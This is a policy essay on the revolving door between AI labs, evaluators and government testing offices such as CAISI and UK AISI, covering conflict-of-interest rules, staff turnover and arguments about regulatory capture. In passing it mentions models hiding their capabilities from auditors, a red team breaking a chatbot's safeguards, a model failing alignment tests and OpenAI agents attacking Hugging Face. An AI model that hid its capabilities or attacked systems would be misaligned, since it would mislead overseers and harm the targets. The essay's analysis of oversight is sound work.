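Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic despite thinking that AI was dangerous. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building AI much smarter than people, and wrote that in a wiser world nobody would be allowed to try.

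He went because labs can do some useful things better than anyone else, such as studying the most capable models, sharing evidence of danger and showing other companies good practice. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things. He would also help write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave, which suited his background in philosophy. He had spent years writing about AI companies from a distance and wanted to see what his ideas looked like in practice.

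Carlsmith took several objections seriously. One, which bore directly on his own job, was that a better constitution won't help much if the main danger is a model that ignores it. He gave this argument some weight but thought the work was worth trying anyway. He also accepted that Anthropic was already absorbing many of the people who care about AI safety, which could discourage criticism of the company, and admitted he was making this worse.

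His agreement on speaking publicly is much like Dean Ball's at OpenAI. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself.

In the comments, one reader asked why Carlsmith, who evaluates Claude's character, would accept shares that could lose value if he recommended stopping. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and his family, and to give them up later if that seemed right. Another Anthropic employee said that friends, status and a secure job biased him far more than his shares did, and that he hardly ever thought about the money when he argued for something costly to the company. A third commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them.

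Nobody can settle that by introspection. But if the employee is right, the usual remedy in US ethics law, selling shares, would leave the larger bias in place.

### Bengio's case for leaving

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, came to the opposite conclusion about lab jobs in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026). He acknowledged that lab staff have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argued that the labs' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough because it can conflict with their main goal of releasing the next model. He rejected the argument that an American company must win to keep China or a less responsible competitor from winning, because he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

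He also warned about self-deception. For years he had told himself that catastrophic risks were remote, because believing this let him keep doing work he loved. He asked lab staff to consider honestly whether they were doing the same.

Bengio wants people to join organizations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He was in effect recruiting, so he had an interest in persuading them. (Carlsmith, of course, had an interest in finding good reasons to take the job.)

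Carlsmith and Bengio give different career advice, but both think the AI race is reckless and want governments or companies to restrain it. Carlsmith was defending one job, while Bengio was addressing everyone at the labs who puts safety first. Carlsmith wrote eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He said he would leave if he decided he had made a mistake.

### Influence, replaceability and speed

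Staying at a lab makes sense only if safety staff can change what it does, and sometimes they can. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after it fell short in alignment tests. People inside the company had to run those tests and argue about the results.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter in July seeking tools to slow AI development. The race continued after the letter, but *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of several labs were calling for a slowdown within days of Jacob Coxon publicly quitting Anthropic on September 9.

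Nolan points out that Coxon's resignation differed from earlier ones because important people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view. His departure was powerful partly because others had stayed, so it would be too simple to conclude that one resignation achieved more than 1,300 signatures did. A chief executive's call for a slowdown also doesn't mean that one has occurred.

Whether anyone can replace the person who leaves matters just as much. Benton described lab staff who feared that less conscientious people would take their places. Suppose a researcher does 10 units of useful safety work a year at a lab, and her replacement would do 8. If she leaves, the lab loses 2 units, not 10. If she would do 5 units at an evaluator that can't otherwise fill the job, her move produces a net gain of 3 units. But if the evaluator had another applicant who would do 4, she adds only 1 unit there,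 and the move produces a net loss of 1.

Bengio's advice is therefore strongest where outside organizations are short of skilled people, which seems true of evaluators. The same reasoning weakens the idea that leaving slows a lab down, because a lab that can quickly replace someone will continue at nearly the same speed.

Whether safety work speeds up AI depends on the job. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped pioneer out of concern for safety, also made chatbots much more useful and so easier to sell. A person who tests for biological weapons risks probably does much less to speed up the next model. Carlsmith thought parts of the safety community had been too fastidious about whether their work speeds up AI, though he saw arguments on both sides.

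### Evaluators' own conflict rules

Evaluators disagree about whether labs should pay them. METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from frontier lab employees. Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid market rates, as they are in older industries. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, accepts donations from lab staff but discloses how much they give.

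| Evaluator | Payment for evaluations | Gifts | Staff with a financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it | Takes free tokens from labs, but no donations from their staff | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest |
| Apollo Research | Charges market rates that don't depend on the result | Takes no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates | Recuses them from evaluating that organization |
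| Transluce | Allows it, but had done no paid evaluations by November 2026 | Takes donations from lab staff | Recuses them if the interest is significant, including a spouse's or dependent's |

In 2025 Transluce received 32 percent of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees. The donors attached no conditions, but they may dislike a finding that their employer's model is dangerous, and a nonprofit would struggle if it lost a third of its income.

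METR avoids this problem but still has donors with an interest in AI. One is Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, who has invested widely in AI companies. Apollo depends less on philanthropists, but a lab that dislikes its work can buy the next evaluation elsewhere. Every evaluator's funding carries some risk to its independence, so it helps that these three publish their rules.

They are less clear about personal relationships. Transluce's rule covers a spouse's shares but doesn't require anyone to step aside because of a friendship. Gyges notes that an accountant would generally have a conflict if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing. In a field this small, a rule that strict might disqualify many people.

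The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of 12 organizations with a common standard called AEF-1. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance* page. One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether any evaluator "simultaneously" works for the lab or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects that this misses people who have just left a lab or are about to join one. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "No". The talks are public because METR, to its credit, disclosed them. A federal official who evaluated a company while negotiating a job there could be committing a crime, as Deap Ubhi's case showed.

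Other fields have stricter rules on conflicts of interest. According to Bak-Coleman, the journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. US heart associations let panelists with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. A rule like that would be useful in cases like Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still held the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent Goodfire from doing the work.

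Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations "clearly captured". His examples show conflicts of interest and weak rules, but he doesn't identify any case of an evaluator softening a finding.

### The one-year rule for financial auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, has a cooling-off rule for auditors. An accounting firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked on its audit for the firm during the year before the new audit begins. Securities regulators have extended the rule to other people who oversee a company's financial reporting.

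The rule lets the auditor take the job at any time, but if she takes it too soon, her old firm can't do the audit and the company has to find another one. A listed company must have an audit, and changing firms is expensive and disruptive, so the company has a good reason to wait before hiring her.

Copying this rule for AI could backfire. A US lab can usually manage without any particular evaluator, so if Anthropic hired METR's lead evaluator to run its safety team, barring METR from evaluating Anthropic for a year would mostly harm the public. A lab could even get rid of a tough evaluator by hiring one of its staff. Restricting the hire itself would make more sense, for instance by having labs promise not to employ anyone who has evaluated them in the past year. This would be a small burden on labs, though it might deter some researchers from evaluation work if they see it as a route to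 a lab job.

Financial auditing rules also restrict people who move from a company to its auditor. They can't work on an audit of any period when the company employed them. A similar rule for AI would keep Benton from evaluating work Anthropic did while he was there but let him evaluate its later work. That line would be hard to draw for a new model trained with methods he had helped develop.

### Auditors by December 31

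On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). The accord commits them to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), but it isn't legally binding. On December 3, the companies and the administration's task force agreed that the labs would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

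That gave them four weeks. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies' deadlines for control standards and board reviews don't come until January, so the auditors will arrive before the standards they would presumably check. Until then, a lab could have a lot of say over what its auditor examines, and a friendly auditor could help it a lot just by agreeing to a narrow audit.

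There may also be too few auditors. If all six companies wanted a team as large as the one METR placed at Anthropic, they would need 36 people in total, and METR lists 25 technical staff. Accounting and cybersecurity firms could do some of the work, such as checking who can copy a model's weights, but few of their staff know how to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do. Large firms may also sell consulting to the labs or resell their models. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, would rule out embedded evaluators that have other significant business with a lab.

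The quickest way to find more specialists is to hire them from the labs. A one-year recusal would be manageable, because someone who had just left Anthropic could still audit the other five companies. She should probably sell her Anthropic shares first, as a recruit to CAISI would.

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of frontier labs. AVERI doesn't carry out audits itself, so it isn't competing for the labs' business. It wants auditors to use confidential information to check a company's safety and security practices as well as its models. It grades audits on four levels, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should work even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. Without such a scale, two labs could both announce that they had hired an auditor, even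 if one had received far less scrutiny.

Another proposal, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* in Tech Policy Press, would have the labs pay evaluators through a common fund instead of directly. The first contributions would come through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. An evaluator that angered one lab would be less likely to lose its income. But an evaluator that recommended stricter rules for every lab could still anger all the fund's contributors, so the fund would need managers from outside the industry.

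The AI Evaluator Forum letter also asks each lab to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This might be the best protection against the influence of friendships and shared assumptions, because a second team could notice problems that the first had been reluctant to mention. Adding a second team at each lab would also double the number of evaluators needed, to 72 if each team had six members, and many of the additional evaluators would probably have to come from the labs.

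## Staff turnover and lost expertise in government

A government office's institutional expertise is what remains after an expert leaves: written records, test methods that other people can run, colleagues she trained, and working relations with the labs. An office with little of this has to start again whenever somebody resigns.

Working relationships with AI companies may be the hardest thing for departing staff to hand over. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team shares such results with the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. A new team member could use the attack software on her first day but would need longer to learn whom to call at OpenAI and how frank that person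 was likely to be.

Small offices lose more from each departure. UK AISI has roughly 100 staff, more than three times as many as CAISI according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so CAISI probably has about 30. If an office has two specialists in each of five fields, such as hacking and biological weapons, and each person has a 25 percent chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that it loses both specialists in at least one field is about 28 percent. With six specialists in each field, the chance of losing all six in at least one field is about 1 in 800.

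That calculation assumes that people leave independently of one another, but a round of layoffs can remove several at once. A new office is especially exposed because most of its staff are recent hires.

### The hiring drive and the 2025 cuts

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told agencies to hire specialists quickly. By the White House's count, this "AI Talent Surge" had brought in more than 150 people by April 2024 and more than 250 by October.

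New federal employees usually spend their first year on probation, when agencies can dismiss them much more easily. Roughly 100 of the 250 recruits had been in their jobs for less than a year when the Trump administration began firing probationary staff in February 2025. It is unclear how many of them were dismissed. The US Digital Service, which had helped recruit the 250, became the home of DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, and 21 of the service's staff resigned together in February.

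The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) looked likely to lose many of its staff. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described reports that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and noted that most of the institute's staff were on probation. Leaders who might have defended them were also leaving or had already left. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of 2025 to run a standards organization, and Elizabeth Kelly had announced two weeks earlier that she was leaving the institute.

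The institute survived. In July 2026 Transformer reported that it was still testing frontier models and was widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, whom the Biden administration had hired. Its agreements with the labs also survived. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing", on updated terms. Signed agreements are useful partly because they can outlast the officials who negotiated them.

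The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, may have fared worse. Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, have been fired or have quit since Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). Its acting director planned to hire about 300 people. Members of Congress complained in August 2026 that little was known about how CISA had replaced the lost knowledge. The losses matter for AI testing because Trump's June executive order gave CISA a role in developing the government's classified tests of models' hacking abilities, as the Office of Senator Budd pointed out.

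### CAISI without a permanent director

Chris Fall, who took over CAISI after Collin Burns's removal, resigned on July 20, 2026, after about three months. A Commerce Department official told Mills that the appointment had always been temporary. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out.

If the appointment was temporary, the department had three months to find a successor. In July it expected to name one within weeks, but ABC News reported in November that there still wasn't one. Arvind Raman, the acting director, also runs NIST, where he had been sworn in less than three weeks before Fall resigned. An acting director can keep the tests going, but may hesitate to start a two-year project or hire a team that a permanent director might not want.

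CAISI had also mostly stopped publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, says that in June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the new executive order. Internal testing continued. In July, CAISI and UK AISI still released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna complained that CAISI no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's AI Action Plan had called for it to study both. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, also asked the White House to let CAISI publish.

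Published reports preserve expertise. Somebody who joins CAISI in 2028 can read how her predecessors ran a test, and outside researchers can find mistakes in the reports. New staff can also learn from internal reports, but they need a security clearance to read classified ones. CAISI has good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model helped with an attack could help an attacker. It could still publish its methods and withhold the dangerous details.

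The halt also makes CAISI's work harder to judge. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer vulnerabilities, or it may have found many but been unable to disclose them.

Some senior CAISI staff may be leaving the office but staying in government. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, and a White House official blamed the planned move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The informal reporting line that ABC News described is consistent with this plan.

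In an office of about 30, three people are a tenth of the staff. The government would keep their knowledge, but CAISI's junior testers would spend less time with the people best placed to train them. Supporters of the arrangement think it could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money.

### A budget for 28 people

CAISI's budget is small enough that one temporary loan made a large difference. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and a government technology fund lent it another $10 million, spread over 2025 and 2026. This gave CAISI about $15 million in 2026, a sixth of UK AISI's £66 million.

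IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead, so $10 million pays for only 28 people. Fiscal year 2026 ended in September, so unless something replaced the loan, CAISI lost funding for about 14 more.

The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for the center for fiscal year 2027. IFP estimates that $26 million would support a limited version of the center and that doing everything in the AI Action Plan would take $84 million. Stable funding might matter almost as much as the amount, because it is hard to offer permanent jobs with money that runs out next year.

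### Departures from the White House

By June 2026, David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan and Thomas Lind had left or were preparing to leave their White House jobs. Losing Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, would further deplete the administration's technical expertise, according to Axios.

High turnover in government isn't limited to AI staff. Stein (2026), in *Nearly Half of Trump's Treasury Appointees Have Left*, describes many departures from a department where most senior officials aren't being recruited by AI labs.

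In October, Trump gave much of the coordinating work to the four leaders of his Super Intelligence Force. They include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, so at least two of them already had agencies to lead. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and the next president could end it.

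The White House is poorly suited to retaining expertise. When a president leaves, his closest advisers leave too, and their papers go to the National Archives. Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices keep more of their files, but their leaders still change. Moving CAISI's senior staff to the White House might give them more influence now, but it might also make their knowledge easier to lose when the presidential term ends in January 2029.

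### Britain after its change of government

UK AISI was eight months old when Labour won the July 2024 election. British civil servants stay in their jobs when ministers leave, and the institute's two leading technical figures, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, both stayed. The institute also kept its testing program and its access to the labs.

But the institute's mission changed in February 2025, when the new government renamed it and explicitly dropped societal issues such as bias and AI-driven disinformation, Meyer reported. That September, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director, according to Transformer.

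The clearest difference between the two institutes is that CAISI lost one director within days and another within months, and then had none, while UK AISI had the same technical leaders for more than two years. But UK AISI has also changed directors, and Christiano stayed at the American institute through a change of president and a change of name.

Leung gave up her full-time posts in September 2026 and Irving is leaving, so Britain's institute has only just begun the harder test of working without the people who built it. If its work is still as good in a year's time, it will have passed that test.

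### Why people left

Low pay, the most common explanation for turnover, fits the known cases poorly. The gap between government and lab salaries was already huge in 2024, so on its own it can't explain why people left when they did. Christiano stayed for more than two years when a lab would surely have paid him far more. According to The Star, Davies, a computer scientist on UK AISI's red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard. Pay probably has more influence on who applies than on who leaves.

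Politics explains the timing of departures better, at least for directors. Kelly and Locascio left around the change of president, and the White House reportedly removed Burns because of his former employer. Fall's case depends on whether one believes the Commerce Department or the reports Khanna cited.

A change of mission doesn't seem to be enough to make people leave. Both institutes changed direction in 2025, and Irving, Leung and Christiano all stayed. In the United States, the change came with threatened layoffs and the lack of a director, so it would be hard to separate the effects of each on more junior staff.

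The effect of lab offers on these departures is harder to assess. Kelly went to Anthropic, but it isn't clear whether she got the offer before she decided to leave government. Irving is leaving to start a nonprofit. Fall is not publicly known to have taken a job at a lab.

This evidence covers only a handful of prominent people. ABC News says that CAISI "has experienced departures" but doesn't say how many, and losing four experienced testers could do more damage than losing a director. To determine whether the departures weakened CAISI, a researcher would need to know how many people worked there each month, how long they had stayed and why they left. The researcher would also need to compare CAISI's tests before and after the departures, which is impossible while most of the results are secret.

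Cairncross's office refused to hand over key documents about the testing framework, despite an agreement in September with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The documents might not cover staffing, but they could help outsiders work out which agency now does what.

### Remedies

Some agencies give their leaders fixed terms. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, serves a four-year term so that she can publish unwelcome numbers without worrying about the next election. That term did not stop Trump from firing Erika McEntarfer in August 2025, about a year and a half into it, after a weak jobs report.

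Fixed terms can still help an agency plan. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, usually hires program managers for three to five years. It loses experts constantly, but it knows roughly when each will leave, so it can recruit a successor in time.

A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its authorized funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. That would make the center harder to abolish or sideline, and the stability might attract recruits, but the White House could still remove the director.

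Career tracks help retain people who would like to stay, since an office that promotes only managers will lose researchers who don't want to manage. NIST can already pay scientists above the ordinary federal scale in special senior posts, and IFP thinks CAISI will need these posts for its team leads. Borrowing staff from other agencies or universities is quicker, but borrowed staff take their experience with them when they go back.

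Writing methods down costs less than any of these and helps no matter why someone leaves, but it can't capture what staff don't know. The agency that maintains US nuclear weapons ran into both missing records and missing knowledge when it tried to make a material called Fogbank again after many years. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. When engineers reconstructed the old process, it didn't work properly. They eventually found that it had depended on an impurity in the original ingredients, which the original workers hadn't known about.

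An AI testing office could look for such gaps before an expert leaves by having a colleague run each important test from the written instructions alone. If the colleague gets a different result, the expert can still explain what the instructions left out.

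## Whether hiring from the labs builds state capacity or invites capture

When a testing office loses an expert, the labs are an obvious place to look for a replacement. The argument for hiring there has four premises:

1. A government can't oversee frontier AI well unless some of its own staff know how labs build and test models.
2. The labs hold most of that knowledge.
3. No other source can supply it quickly enough.
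4. The public gains more from the recruits' knowledge than it loses from any bias they bring.

The argument that such hiring invites capture also has four:

1. People who come from the labs, or hope to work there, have a financial interest in the labs' success or share their outlook.
2. In government, they have discretion over things that matter to the labs.
3. Ethics rules and other safeguards remove only some of the resulting bias.
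4. What the office decides or publishes therefore shifts in the labs' favor.

Someone could accept the whole capture argument and still want to hire from the labs, because a slightly biased test may be better than an incompetent one. The disagreement is over whether the harm from the bias outweighs the benefit of the knowledge. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a shift in the labs' favor is capture only if the labs intended it.

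### Does the government need people from the labs?

Ignorance has already weakened the regulation of technology companies. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who work on AI policy. One, from a philanthropic foundation, said that companies had sometimes broken long-standing rules for about ten years because enforcers didn't understand what was happening. The interviewee's example was Facebook, which had let advertisers target housing ads by race.

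Dickinson would reply that no amount of hiring can fix this, because lawmakers and agencies can never gather all the scattered, fast-changing knowledge they would need. He thinks they should mostly leave new technologies to general laws on matters such as fraud and injury, which courts apply case by case. This is a good argument against writing detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months, but a weaker one against testing, because a tester only has to find out what one model can do now. Relying on courts also means that action tends to come after somebody has been hurt.

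People can learn to test or attack models outside the labs, so the labs don't hold all the knowledge that overseers need. Companies also don't dominate the published evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

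But a count of citations leaves out most of what the labs know, because they haven't published it. In nine of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, experts said that companies influenced policy by controlling what information they released. A former lab employee usually can't reveal her old employer's secrets, but she knows what records a lab is likely to keep and can ask for them.

The claim that only the labs can supply people quickly enough is therefore strong for a few jobs but weak for most. If CAISI wanted one person with frontier training experience in each of five fields, five of its roughly 30 staff would have to come from the labs. It also seems able to recruit good people. Dean Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, accepted in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the American and British institutes had, by most accounts, hired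 able staff.

The premise about gains and losses is the hardest to test. Suppose testers with no lab experience would find 40 percent of a model's serious flaws and report them all, while lab-trained testers would find 70 percent but play down a fifth of those. The government would then learn of 56 percent of the flaws by hiring from the labs. It would be better off doing so unless the lab-trained testers played down more than about 43 percent of what they found.

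But this calculation treats every flaw alike. A biased tester has most reason to play down a flaw that would delay a release, which may be the one that matters most. A government that trusts a falsely reassuring report may also take fewer precautions than one with no report. Still, bias is often easier to correct than ignorance. A second tester can notice that a colleague has played down a flaw, but adding a second tester doesn't help if neither knows how to find it.

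### What there is to capture in a testing office

CAISI may be worth capturing even though it can't license a model or fine its developer, because its staff make several kinds of decision that a lab would like to influence.

CAISI staff choose what to test. A lab whose model is unusually good at hacking would prefer that they spend their time testing it on biology. Staff can also help decide what counts as a worrying result. If a model completes 55 percent of a set of dangerous tasks, raising the threshold for concern from 50 to 60 percent clears the model without anyone tampering with the test.

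Standards can matter for longer, because they outlast any one model. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complains in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that companies such as Scale AI set or helped to set many safety standards at the British and American institutes. Working with a company isn't capture, since somebody has to build the tests, but Scale sells data to AI developers and so had a reason to keep them happy. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' own evaluation frameworks and safety techniques also work as a means of legal influence. An official who helped develop one of these methods at a lab will naturally, and perhaps rightly, think well of it.

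The easiest way for an official to favor a lab is to hold back a report. This is almost impossible to detect when her office rarely publishes.

Events in 2026 have made all these decisions more valuable. A bad result used to mainly embarrass a lab, but during the dispute over export controls on Anthropic's models it could have prolonged a ban. Access before release also lets officials see products early that could move a share price. Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, an official could profit by trading illegally on that knowledge, without doing the company any favors.

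*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. None has passed, but if one does, the new regulator will probably adopt many of the methods and thresholds that CAISI's staff are settling on now.

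### Interests, outlook and safeguards

Some people who move from the labs have a financial interest in them, and selling their shares removes most of it. Their outlook is harder to assess. Experts in seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews worried that policymakers defer to AI executives and engineers because of their status. None suggested that regulators had come to see themselves as part of the AI industry, as Kwak thought bank regulators had done in finance. But the interviews took place in January and February 2024, when the US institute had barely begun hiring.

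One interviewee said that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme regulation less likely. Critics and defenders of hiring from the labs could disagree about whether the same aide's advice showed industry bias or better judgment. Settling that would require knowing whether the rules the aide advised against would have worked.

Recruits who are especially worried about AI may be strict with the labs, but some critics still see a risk of capture. R Street, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the "Baptists" in the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation. The name comes from bans on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because they could sell more illegal liquor. By this account, an official who sincerely wants strict rules could help the largest labs, because smaller competitors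 might be unable to afford compliance. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025) also warns that powerful organizations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly.

In 2024, few of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed shared this worry. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI rules to limit competition. One of the three thought AI companies didn't yet have that goal because they hadn't turned their technology into successful products, which they have since done. Another thought legal barriers hardly mattered because training a model cost a billion dollars anyway.

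Anyone making the capture argument has to say whether they expect an official to be too lenient or too strict with the labs. If leniency counts as a favor to them and strictness counts as protecting them from competitors, nothing she does could be evidence against capture. Leniency is the more plausible worry for an evaluator, since finding a flaw in a large lab's model isn't much of a favor to that lab.

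Safeguards almost certainly leave some bias in place. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that government reviews of conflicts are less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics officials don't know the companies or the jobs people do there. Training the officials could fix that, but it couldn't remove friendships or a shared view of acceptable risk.

### Has policy shifted towards the labs?

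Wei and colleagues interviewed experts from government, academia and civil society, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI, and asked which channels of influence mattered most. These came up most often:

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
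| Academic capture | Influencing researchers whom policymakers listen to | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only helpful ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to people they admire | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists and what they publish | 7 |

The revolving door isn't on this list. Some experts thought it wasn't yet a major problem, while others expected it to become one once the government had AI rules to enforce. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because nearly all credible experts either had ties to the industry or would want a job in it after leaving government.

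The counts may understate the importance of staff moves, because a former official can also lobby, set agendas and lend a company status. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who took a stake in the AI company Mistral. According to Wei and colleagues, he had been known as a critic of the technology industry but then lobbied for an exemption in the EU AI Act that would have helped Mistral.

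Even so, most of the interviewees didn't think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), by contrast, call capture an emergency in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds involved shaping public debate and breaking or stretching existing laws. They say that the study doesn't measure how much capture occurs. A count based on news stories can't do that, since it includes lobbying whether or not the lobbying works and misses whatever journalists don't find out.

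Public comments don't settle the question either. Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies were using comments alone to overwhelm regulators with information, and they note that a rule can match an industry's wishes without being the result of capture. But comments are the most visible way to influence a rule, so an industry with better private access might not use them much.

A lab can also try to shape the law without former employees in government. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Officials who knew how labs work might have been among the first to spot such a weakness.

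If CAISI did become more lenient, the cause might be pressure from the White House rather than from the labs. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns of what it calls the inverse of capture, in which the overseer abuses its power. A government could retaliate against labs that fall out of favor, or use safety reporting as cover for surveillance. Staff who know the labs might recognize a pretext sooner than others, but they would have trouble resisting it in an office whose director the White House can remove within days.

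No study has yet shown that hiring from the labs shifted an AI testing office's decisions. Such an effect is plausible, because patent examiners favored their future employers.

### Ball's case for private overseers

Ball thinks it is a mistake to make one government agency responsible for all AI regulation. He accepts that regulators of complex technologies tend to defer to the companies that understand them, but he is at least as worried about the influence of other industries. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, all of whom could lobby a central regulator to slow it down. For example, they might ask for a rule requiring licensed professionals to review an AI's work. If he is right, an agency might need some people from the labs just to tell it when such a rule makes no technical sense.

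He also expects Congress to underfund any such agency, as he says it has underfunded the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on chips. CAISI's $10 million budget supports his prediction.

Under Ball's proposal, the government would authorize several private bodies to certify labs that volunteer for oversight. A certified lab would be protected from some lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball thinks labs would trust a neutral private body with sensitive information more readily than they would a regulator.

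Private bodies would still need people who understand frontier models, and would recruit many of them from the labs. Staff would then move between the labs and organizations that federal conflict-of-interest law doesn't cover. Labs might also choose whichever body was easiest to satisfy. Ball includes safeguards against that. His plan might reduce the number of specialists the government has to hire, but the government would still need some who understood the labs well enough to tell whether the safeguards were working and to catch a lax certifier.

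### Four invented officials

The two arguments apply very differently to different people. Suppose that four officials work on frontier AI:

| Official | Came from | Shares in labs | Power | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | A lab | Sold them all | Tests models' hacking abilities at CAISI | Probably another lab |
| Luis | A university | None | Sets CAISI's thresholds for concern | Hopes for a job at any lab |
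| Helen | A lab | $2 million, with a waiver | Advises the White House on export controls | Her old lab |
| Omar | An independent evaluator | None | Decides which CAISI reports to publish | None, as he will stay until he retires |

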